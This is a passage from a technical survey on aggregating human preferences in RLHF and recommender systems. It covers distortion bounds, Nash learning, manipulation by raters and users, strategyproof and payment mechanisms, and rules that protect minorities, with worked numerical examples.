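| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
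| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Suppose also that Z makes up 99% of the candidates that raters see. The scores of X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, because a few users like it a lot, and X beats Z 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore scores Y above X.

This mistake would be harmless if the trained model could write Z. But suppose the reference model almost never writes Z, and writes X and Y equally often. Training can't make Z common within the permitted distance, so the choice is in effect between X and Y. Training favors Y, which makes average utility about 6.5 times lower than it would be with X. In a similar example with β = 10, X is worth 0.1 to the majority, the minority is 0.02% of people, Z makes up 99.999% of the candidates, and average utility is lower by a factor of 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that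 the loss in such cases grows exponentially with β.

The example relies on a strange mismatch, since raters almost always see an answer that the reference model almost never writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper studies a version of RLHF that caps the fitted scores before training the language model. In a representative case, the distortion of this version is proportional to β times B, up to logarithmic factors, where B limits how far the candidates' probabilities differ from the reference model's on a log scale. The loss therefore stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. If the candidates come from the reference model, the distortion is of order β, which no rule can improve on by more than a constant factor.

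The exponential result therefore bears more on how developers collect data than on RLHF itself. The risk is small when developers sample candidates from the model they are about to train, and greater when they use comparisons collected for an older model or candidates from many different models. Deliberately varied candidates, such as those in Community Alignment, reveal more disagreement but also increase the mismatch, so developers who use them have a reason to cap the scores.

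### Maximal lotteries

A Condorcet winner achieves the optimal bound, but one may not exist. A maximal lottery extends the idea to cycles by choosing an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option has a positive average margin over the lottery's choice. The margin of x over y is the share of people who prefer x minus the share who prefer y.

Suppose that A beats B by a margin of 0.2, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.6. Let the lottery choose the three with probabilities a, b and c. None of them gains on the lottery if

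A: 0.2b − 0.6c = 0

B: −0.2a + 0.4c = 0

C: 0.6a − 0.4b = 0

So b is three times c and a is twice c. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. (Margins this large can arise only if some raters are themselves inconsistent, since a consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three majorities. Halving all the margins removes this problem and gives the same lottery.)

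The lottery differs from the Borda ranking, which ties B and C because each wins 55% of its comparisons on average. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always chooses it. In the earlier 60–40 profile over A, B and C, the lottery always chooses A, while Borda chooses B.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed a training method in 2024 that applies this idea to language models. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't give each answer a score. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Two copies of the language model then play a game in which each tries to write answers that people would prefer to the other's, while paying a penalty for straying from the reference model. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can do better by changing its behaviour. At that point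 the trained model satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(κ · P(y ≻ π))

where P(y ≻ π) is the share of people who prefer y to an answer drawn from the model itself. RLHF has the same formula with a fixed score r(y) in place of this share.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the optimal distortion D for any reference model, any permitted distance from it, and any way of sampling pairs that includes every pair. The proof uses the straight-line inequality once. At equilibrium, the model doesn't lose to any other model within the permitted distance, including the one with the highest average utility. In the example with X, Y and Z, Nash learning selects X because 71% of people prefer it to Y in a direct comparison.

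The guarantee can require a lot of data. If Z makes up 99% of the candidates and X and Y half a percent each, only one comparison in 20,000 is between X and Y, so the developer may wait a long time for the information the method needs. Training is also harder because each copy's best strategy changes whenever the other copy changes. Developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play, in which the model trains against answers from its earlier versions.

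Another drawback of maximal lotteries is randomness. When preferences form a cycle, two people who ask the same question can get different answers for no reason that either would accept. This matters little for a poem, but more for medical advice. Maximal lotteries also handle near-copies imperfectly. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact duplicate of an answer makes no difference, but adding a near-copy can still change the lottery.

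Nash learning also doesn't protect subgroups. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the reference model, Nash learning always gives A. Average utility is 0.6, the most that any single answer or lottery can achieve, so no average utility is lost even though 40% of users get zero utility.

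### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A chatbot with information about its users can give different people different answers. If the relevant groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately in each one. But users belong to many groups at once, and twenty overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations, most of them with very little data.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) gives an algorithm for this case. For each group, the algorithm keeps a lottery over the answers and a weight for that lottery. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, asks for one comparison, and then updates those groups' lotteries and weights. After training, the chatbot uses the average of all these mixtures.

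With enough comparisons, the distortion within every listed group is at most D, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. The algorithm can need less data if it compares an answer it currently favours with a random alternative. For six answers, this reduces one factor in the data requirement from 15 to 5.

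Groups whose members largely agree get a stronger guarantee. Let s be the average utility members would get if each received their own favourite answer, minus the average utility of the best single lottery for the group. The loss is at most (D − 1) · s, plus sampling error. Suppose β is 5, so D is 2.53, and members would average 0.80 with their favourites and 0.75 with the best lottery. Ignoring sampling error, the loss is at most 1.53 × 0.05, or about 0.08, so members get at least 0.67 on average. The general guarantee ensures only 0.75/2.53, or 0.30. If all members share a favourite that the model is allowed to give, s is zero and any loss comes from sampling error.

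The developer must list the groups in advance, and people in unlisted groups get no guarantee of their own. The algorithm also needs group membership to be informative about preferences. If it isn't, no method can guarantee better than D. The benchmark is what a group's own members want, so the guarantee doesn't account for how their answers affect others.

### Do worst cases predict ordinary losses?

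Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people tasted four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and assigned 3,369 respondents to six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithms received only one simulated comparison per respondent. The researchers then used other respondents' ratings to measure how well the result suited each group.

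A second study used synthetic ratings from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which played sixteen characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. As each character, it rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion in the worst-off group, averaged over many runs.

| | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
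| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised the population's average utility but gave the worst-off group less utility than a randomly chosen coffee would have. Random choice did badly in the other study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

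These losses are far below the theoretical limits. The simulated respondents always chose the option they had rated higher, so β was infinite and no theoretical guarantee applied. When the researchers set β to 4, for which D is about 2.07, the groupwise algorithm's worst-group distortion was 1.09 in the coffee study and 1.06 in the synthetic one. But the studies had only four and six options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. They also fitted lotteries over fixed options and did not train a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a real chatbot.

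Older work on elections also finds that Borda does much better on average than in the worst case. Its worst-case distortion is unbounded even with full rankings, yet Boutilier and colleagues proved that it is the best rule on average if people's utilities are drawn uniformly at random. They also found very low average distortion for Borda and several similar rules, both in simulations and on a real dataset. But uniform random utilities leave out the pattern that causes most of the trouble, in which a small group has much more at stake than everyone else. Borda's good average results are therefore more reassuring for matters of taste than for questions like student aid.

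The ratio also depends on which level of utility counts as zero. In the near-worst case above, average utility was 0.20 for the best answer and 0.08 for the others, a loss of 60%. Suppose instead that every answer is worth at least 0.5 to everyone, the differences between answers are half as large, and β is 10 instead of 5. People make the same choices as before, but the averages are 0.60 and 0.54, so the loss is 10%. A distortion of 2.5 is therefore much less alarming if every answer is decent than if the worst answers are useless.

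Gölz and colleagues estimate a plausible β by supposing that a person would choose the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time. β is then about 4.6 and D is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case, although the average user would get only 43% of the achievable benefit. The small losses in the experiments suggest that this limit is seldom reached when preferences are broadly similar. The greater concern for developers is prompts on which a few people have a lot to gain, because average results over all prompts could easily hide the losses there.

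### What would richer feedback reveal?

Asking each person for more than one comparison can recover some of the missing information. In the near-worst case, each person could compare the special answer with two of the others. If everyone were indifferent and each choice were independent, a person would choose the special answer both times or reject it both times in half of cases. In the actual population this happens about 62% of the time, because the enthusiasts choose the special answer twice and many other people reject it twice. The excess over half shows that people's preferences conflict, which one comparison per person cannot show.

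Two such comparisons don't show which side feels strongly. The responses would agree just as often if 20% of people strongly disliked the special answer and 80% mildly liked it. A third comparison separates the two cases, because about 24% of people choose the special answer all three times if the minority loves it, compared with 19% if the minority hates it.

The developer has to record which responses came from the same person and use a method that takes this into account. Gölz and colleagues find that the limit D still applies to Borda and maximal lotteries however many comparisons each person makes, because these methods use only the total for each pair.

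With stronger assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows this when a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features and the developer can ask about any trade-off between features. For example, the developer can ask each person about a randomly chosen trade-off, such as more detail for less warmth, written as a vector q. The developer adds q to a running total if the person accepts the trade and subtracts it if they refuse. With enough people, the total points in the same direction as people's average weights, which determine which answer is best on average.

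This is consistent with the impossibility result because it relies on an assumption about intensity. Ge and colleagues give every person's list of weights the same overall length, so a person who cares little about one feature must care more about others. This rules out a population in which some people have more at stake than the rest. The procedure also requires a language model that can write a pair of answers for any trade-off, which may be difficult in practice.

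Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person is not enough to learn how unequally an answer's benefits are spread, which matters for objectives other than the average. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to learn the whole distribution of preferences. One graded comparison, in which people also indicate whether their preference is strong, is also enough. Many datasets record such grades, so some developers could use them without collecting new data.

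Another option is to show users three answers and ask for the best. Suppose half of users want a religious answer to a question about grief, half want a secular one, and the chatbot offers one religious answer and two equally good secular ones. Votes on every pair split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But when all three answers appear together, the religious answer gets half of the votes and each secular answer gets a quarter, whereas indifferent users would give each a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of correlation between preferences can be identified from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise comparisons, and gives an efficient way to estimate it.

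Developers could also record how long people take to choose. Halpern and colleagues point to research that uses response times to gauge the intensity of preferences, assuming that people decide faster when they feel strongly. In the opening example, the 20% would probably answer quickly and the 80% slowly. Response times are easy to collect, but raters may also respond slowly because an answer is long, or because they are tired or interrupted. Grades have a different weakness, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

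## Can raters and users gain by misreporting?

Graded comparisons show how strongly people feel only if they grade honestly. A rater who knows that "much better" moves the model further than "slightly better" has a reason to choose "much better" every time. The results so far mostly assume that people report what they prefer, apart from random errors. Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by reporting a false preference, whatever everyone else reports.

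### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With two options, majority vote is strategyproof, since a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that this breaks down with more options. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- Any profile allowed. The rule picks a winner whatever the rankings are.
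- Three possible winners. There are at least three options that win under some profile.
- No dictator. There is no single voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.
- Strategyproofness. Nobody can gain by reporting a false ranking.

Adding randomness to the voting rule helps little. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof random rule must be a random mixture of simple rules, each of which either follows one voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed options.

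The Borda count, which RLHF approximates, is easy to manipulate. In the earlier profile, 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the Borda scores when raters report honestly and when they don't.

| What raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| A's supporters report A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
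| B's supporters respond with C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

A's supporters only have to lie when they compare B with C, and A wins if just over a third of them do so. But B's supporters can lie in response, and then C wins even though every rater prefers B to C.

How much A's supporters gain from the first lie depends on the optimisation strength κ. Suppose they value A at 1 and C at 0, and the reference model writes the three answers equally often. At κ = 10, the lie raises A's share of the trained model's answers from about 5% to 93%, so they gain unless they value B at more than about 0.93. At κ = 1, the lie raises A's share only from 38% to 43% and triples C's share to 33%, so they gain only if they value B at less than about 0.18. Strong optimisation therefore increases the incentive to lie as well as the majority's advantage.

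Even when choosing between only two answers, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Someone with a mild preference might honestly choose their favourite 60% of the time, but choosing it every time would give their preference more weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that this incentive disappears if raters always choose the option they prefer, because they then cannot exaggerate any further. The result assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the trained model faces the same two-way choices as the raters did, so it does not cover prompts with three competing answers.

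Exaggeration also harms the group. As the Pell Grant example showed, noisy choices reveal something about how strongly people feel, and strategic raters remove that information.

### Who has a motive?

An and Du argue that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. But a rater must also care about the result and be able to change it.

Paid raters seldom meet both conditions. They usually follow written guidelines, have little personal stake in most prompts, and may lose work if they often disagree with the developer. Some may still favour a cause. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives and inattention among the reasons not to take labels at face value.

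Among paid raters, careless or improvised answers are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot, especially about values. Removing highly inconsistent raters from the data changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Rewarding honesty does not fix this, because these raters have no settled preference to report.

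Ordinary users have a stake in the product, but a single thumbs-up hardly changes a chatbot shared by millions. A feed responds much more to its user's own clicks, so users have a reason to steer it. Organised groups can also change what others see, as when mainstream readers over-rate niche books to help fans of those books. Sellers have the clearest motive, since recommendations affect what people buy.

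Sellers and political groups can also create fake accounts, which is a different problem from misreporting by real participants. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about whether a fixed set of voters will report honestly. Fake accounts add voters to that set, so even a strategyproof rule gives the wrong result if one person controls many of the votes. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) cites Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years. Platforms need identity checks and fraud detection as well as a good voting rule.

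### Do people adjust their clicks?

The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one random group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information. The player actually chose all the songs at random.

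People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. Some people may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But the second group's instructions never mentioned the like and dislike buttons, and that group still used them less than the group given no information.

The researchers had also told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average than the other half and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. These participants seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster.

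The experiment did not measure what participants really thought of each song, so more frequent clicking does not show that they clicked falsely. Their comments afterwards are more direct evidence of misreporting. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many like them. About 47% described steering algorithms in daily life, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its estimates varied widely between runs.

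Some people also try to steer other people's feeds. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 American users. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with content to shape their own recommendations, and 32 had interacted or avoided interacting with content to influence what others saw. Most of those who interacted to influence others' feeds wanted to promote creators or causes they supported, while many who avoided interacting wanted to stop harmful content from spreading. The sample is small, and the survey cannot show whether these efforts worked.

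If users may click "like" to see more of the same content, platforms should be careful about treating a like as a sign of enjoyment. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes because users dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct them. A platform that compares two algorithms by engagement could then choose the worse one. Likes recorded under one algorithm may also be poor predictors of behaviour under another, because users adapt to what they believe the system measures. When a platform publishes its ranking weights, as X does, outsiders can check them, but users also learn which actions count most.

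Steering can sometimes improve the platform's information. Someone who clicks "like" on a mediocre song to get more punk has thought about what they want, so that like may be more informative than an idle click. But the platform has to interpret it as a request about future songs, and it cannot tell from the log which likes are requests and which reflect ordinary enjoyment.

### What does honesty cost?

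*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. One example has two raters and two answers. The first rater cares only about one feature, say detail, and the second only about another, say warmth. The first answer has half a unit of each, and the second has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth.

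If both raters are honest, the system picks the first answer, which has the higher total utility (1 versus 0.75) and gives the first rater 0.5. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the reports about warmth cancel out. The system then picks the second answer, which gives the first rater 0.75 and the second rater nothing.

The damage can be far worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater pretends to care a lot about a feature that nobody cares about. The system then picks an answer that is slightly better for that rater and almost worthless to everyone else. The case is extreme because the method lets this rater report a preference as strong as all the others' combined.

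Removing the incentive to lie can lower welfare just as much. Without further assumptions, a strategyproof method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters. Suppose 40 raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and one further answer is everyone's second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total welfare of almost 40. Always choosing the same rater's favourite gives about 1, which is about 2.5% of that. Choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn rater does no better, and neither does a rule that chooses between two fixed answers if it leaves out the shared second choice.

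This limit is a worst case, and it disappears under some restrictions on the options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median rule that works if the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The developer estimates the weight each rater gives each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model on those medians, using cautious estimates where data are scarce.

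Suppose two raters give humour a weight of 1 and three give it −1. The average is −0.2, so a system that uses the average reduces humour. If one of the first two reports a weight of 3, the average rises to 0.2 and the system adds humour. The median stays at −1 whatever that rater reports. With finite data, estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

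Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that welfare approaches the optimum as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median as close to the average when there are many raters, which is false if preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the information benefits students on average, but its median value is negative. A median rule would leave the information out however many students took part, because it prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strong preferences are, even when they are genuine.

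### Payments for truthful feedback

Money can make honesty worthwhile without ignoring strong preferences. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask raters for probabilities instead of single choices. In their example, one rater gives the first of two answers 60% and all the others give it 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 33%. By claiming 87%, the lone rater raises this to exactly 60%, however many others disagree. (An average would be harder to move: with ten raters, the lone rater could raise it from 24% to 28% at most.)

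The remedy, from auction theory, is to charge each rater for the loss their report causes others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to groups that share one model, such as several hospitals. Suppose one hospital values a formal style at 5, and the others together value a plain one at 4. The model becomes formal, and the first hospital pays 4, for a gain of 1. If the formal style were worth only 3 to that hospital, it could still win by claiming 5, but it would pay 4 and so lose 1.

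Sun and colleagues prove that such payments make honest reporting each group's best strategy, and that without them groups can gain by exaggerating in most cases. They also tested the payments on Llama-2 7B with simulated groups, for example one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. A group gained by overstating its size or by pretending to dislike what the other group wanted. With payments, honesty gave the best net result in every case tested. The tests covered only two kinds of lie, and the researchers chose among blends of existing models to save computation.

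Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group, to find out what the model would have been without that group. Reusing models saved during training avoids these extra runs but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but can produce negative payments.

Payments seem practical for a few organisations that already share the costs of a model, but much less practical for the public. Park and colleagues suggest that governments could impose the payments through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust what they pay raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments also raise a fairness problem, because what people would pay depends on how much money they have. For example, the students who would gain the most from information about the Pell Grant are also the ones who would struggle most to pay for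 it.

### Limiting each person's influence

Designers of recommender systems can instead accept that some ratings will be false and limit the damage. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, find that nearest-neighbour methods are easy to manipulate, because false profiles can remain among a user's neighbours while honest ones drop out. They prove a limit on the damage for another class of methods, which they call linear. These methods in effect mix predictions learned from honest ratings with predictions learned from manipulated ones. As a user rates more products, the predictions learned from honest ratings usually fit that user better and get more weight.

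If a share r of the data is false and the user has rated n products, the average distortion of the predictions is at most

(1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

The average loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half the distortion. With 10% false data and 21 ratings, the distortion is at most 0.005, so accuracy falls by at most about five percentage points, for example from 80% to 75%. If half the data were false, keeping the same limit would require about 139 ratings. In tests on Netflix data, two methods from the classes that Yan and Van Roy recommend stayed within the limit, while a nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it.

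The guarantee is an average over products, so predictions for one particular product may still be badly wrong, and a seller may care about only that product. Allouah and colleagues instead require that removing any one voter changes no item's score by more than a fixed amount L, so F dishonest voters can move a score by at most F · L. Neither the average nor the ordinary median meets this requirement, because if only one person has rated a video, both equal that person's rating.

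One of their solutions adds a pull towards zero to the median. The score is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ(i)|

where θ(i) is voter i's rating. With L = 0.1, a single rating of 100 gives a score of only 0.1. If 50 honest people rate an item 3 and ten attackers rate it −100, the score stays at 3, while the average would be about −14. Allouah and colleagues combine such rules with a method that puts harsh and generous raters on a common scale.

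A small honest audience faces the same limit as a small group of manipulators. With L = 0.1, an item that everyone rates 3 needs 30 ratings to reach that score, so a niche film with ten devoted fans scores only 1. A larger L would raise the film's score, but it would also give each dishonest voter more power.

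## Which other rules protect minorities?

To protect a minority, a rule has to guarantee it some share of the outcome or some minimum benefit. Capping each person's influence is not enough. The rules covered so far do little to provide such guarantees. Maximal lotteries can give a 60% majority everything, and the groupwise distortion guarantee covers only groups that the developer has listed. Some alternatives give everyone the same system, while others give different people different answers or feeds.

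### Raising the worst-off group

An egalitarian rule judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this idea to groups of raters. If r_g is a reward model for group g, their method chooses the language model π that maximises

min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − (1/κ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The developer rarely knows the groups, so the method first infers them. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes their recorded choices most probable. It then refits each reward model to the comparisons of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer also trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and moving the language model towards what that group prefers.

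In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The conflict was mild because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so one review could satisfy both groups.

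A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. For three pairs of groups, the table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's when judging for each group.

| Training | Pair 1 (A / B) | Pair 2 (A / B) | Pair 3 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58% / 60% | 55% / 56% | 58% / 56% |
| Ordinary RLHF, equal numbers of raters | 56% / 52% | 54% / 54% | 56% / 53% |
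| Ordinary RLHF, ten A raters for each B rater | 55% / 45% | 54% / 46% | 56% / 45% |

With ten A raters for each B rater, ordinary RLHF left group B worse off than no training. This is good evidence of the problem, but the evidence for the remedy is weaker. The researchers appear to have trained the MaxMin reward models on equal numbers of raters, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. In that comparison, group B's advantage is only two to eight points, and the test used only 50 prompts.

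It is also hard to say which group is worst off. Comparisons only reveal differences between answers, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would fit the data equally well. Such constants don't affect ordinary RLHF, but they can change which group has the lowest reward. In the Pell Grant example, the information costs high-income students 0.1 and gives low-income students 1. The developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group, and the result depends heavily on that decision (ignoring the penalty for leaving the reference model):

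| What counts as zero for each group | How often the chatbot includes the information |
|---|---|
| The answer without the information | Never |
| The answer that the group likes less | 9% of the time |
| The answer that the group likes more | 91% of the time |

In the last row, including the information with probability p gives high-income students a loss of 0.1p relative to their preferred answer and low-income students a loss of 1 − p. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/1.1.

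An egalitarian rule can also impose large losses on some people for tiny gains to others. Suppose one answer is worth 0.2 to everyone, and another is worth 0.19 to 1% of people and 1 to the rest. The rule picks the first. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues mention a milder option, Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities. It also favours equality, ranking an answer worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, although the averages are the same. But in the first example, it would pick the second answer.

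The result also depends on how many groups the developer allows for. If the developer allows for two and the raters form three, the smallest group shares whichever reward model fits it better and has little influence on that model. Allowing for many groups leaves each with little data, and a single unusual group can then determine everybody's answers.

### Answers in proportion to support

A proportional rule gives each answer with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship matches those shares exactly by picking one person at random and giving their favourite answer. But pairwise comparisons do not reveal how many people rank an answer first.

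Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work from an upper limit instead. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each of its rivals. The share of people who rank y first therefore cannot exceed y's worst result in a two-way vote:

u(y) = the smallest P(y ≻ y′) over all rivals y′

Their rule gives each answer in proportion to this limit:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y′)

In the profile where 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The model then gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the raters' first choices. The rule does less well if half the raters rank the answers B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every limit is then one half, so each answer appears a third of the time. A appears although nobody ranks it first, and B and C get only two thirds of their proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove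 that, with m answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every answer more than 2/m of its proportional share, which is two thirds for three answers and 10% for 20.

The rule also limits manipulation. A group with a share w of the raters can raise its favourite to at most (1 + w)/2 of the outputs by misreporting, so the favourite of a 20% group can never exceed 60%.

Proportionality conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to always output an answer that beats every other, if one exists. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each u(y) by exp(c · u(y)). The rule is proportional at c = 0, and as c grows it increasingly favours the answer with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

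In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the rule's choices at c = 0 beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But every film got at least 49% of its proportional share under the rule, while RLHF and Nash learning each gave nothing to at least one film that some people ranked first. The differences were smaller in tests on a language model with ordinary prompts. The guaranteed fraction was 50% for one set of groups, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation, and 14% for another, compared with 13%. These figures are noisy because GPT-4.1 both simulated the raters and judged which group each answer suited. The method needs about as much computation as RLHF.

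Proportional outputs also give many users an answer meant for somebody else, as described earlier. Proportionality therefore suits lists better than single answers. A page of ten film recommendations for new visitors can include two for a minority of 20%, and everyone in that minority will see both.

### What does each rule do to each person?

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare rules by their effects on individuals. As in their work on strategic raters, each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and each prompt offers two answers. Let d be the list of differences in features between the first answer and the second, and p the probability that the model gives the first. The model's impact is

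ψ = average over prompts of (p − ½) · d

This is how much of each feature the model adds, compared with a model that picks at random. If θ(i) lists the weights that person i gives to the features, that person's gain over random choice is

U(i) = θ(i) · ψ

where the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. One short list of numbers therefore determines how a model affects everyone. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and every impact inside it corresponds to a model that a developer could in principle train. Choosing a rule then means choosing a point in this shape.

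Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, and answers vary in two features, detail and warmth. On the first kind, one answer has four more units of detail than the other but four fewer of warmth. On the second, one answer has four more units of both. Three people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0. A fourth gives detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 1.5. Everyone prefers the more detailed, warmer answer on the second kind of prompt, so all the rules choose it. The rules differ in how often they choose the more detailed but colder answer on the first kind.

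| Rule | How often the model gives the cold answer | Gain for each of the three | Gain for the fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 2.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| Public-spirited | 79% | 1.58 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random dictatorship | 75% | 1.50 | −0.75 | 0.94 |
| Harm-bounded | 60% | 1.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Egalitarian | 43% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The utilitarian rule maximises the average and leaves the fourth person much worse off than random choice would. The harm-bounded rule maximises the average provided nobody falls below a floor, which is zero here. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people the floor protects, so the fourth person counts as 1.2 people in the example.

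The public-spirited rule allows a personal loss if the group gains enough from it. For a chosen degree of public spirit s between 0 and 1, it requires

(1 − s) · personal loss ≤ s · average gain

The table uses s = ½, so nobody may lose more than people gain on average. At s = 0, the rule becomes the harm-bounded rule with a floor of zero.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof, and a developer can usually build it into a single model that has the same average effect on everyone, rather than drawing a person for each prompt. Ordinary RLHF also reaches 75% in this example if κ is 1 and raters always choose the answer they prefer. But as in the Pell Grant example, random dictatorship ignores how much people care, so it can lose almost all the achievable welfare.

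The researchers applied the rules to the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, estimated from at least 20 responses each. Under the utilitarian rule, RLHF and random dictatorship, some annotators fared worse than they would have under random choice. A floor prevented this but left annotators worse off on average. Most of the loss came from protecting a few annotators, so a strict floor nearly gives people with very unusual tastes a veto.

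These results are calculations from estimated preferences, and nobody trained a chatbot on them. They also assume that utility is a weighted sum of 15 features. Adding squared features changed the results little, since ignoring them lowered welfare by at most 4% on any of the four datasets. In such estimates, someone who answers very consistently appears to have strong preferences, and so counts for more in the average. A floor of zero avoids this problem, because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses.

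### Notes that both sides find helpful

Bridging-based ranking aims to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides", according to a definition quoted in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). In practice, this usually means promoting items that are approved of by people who normally disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes helpful (1), somewhat helpful (½) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if it scores high enough.

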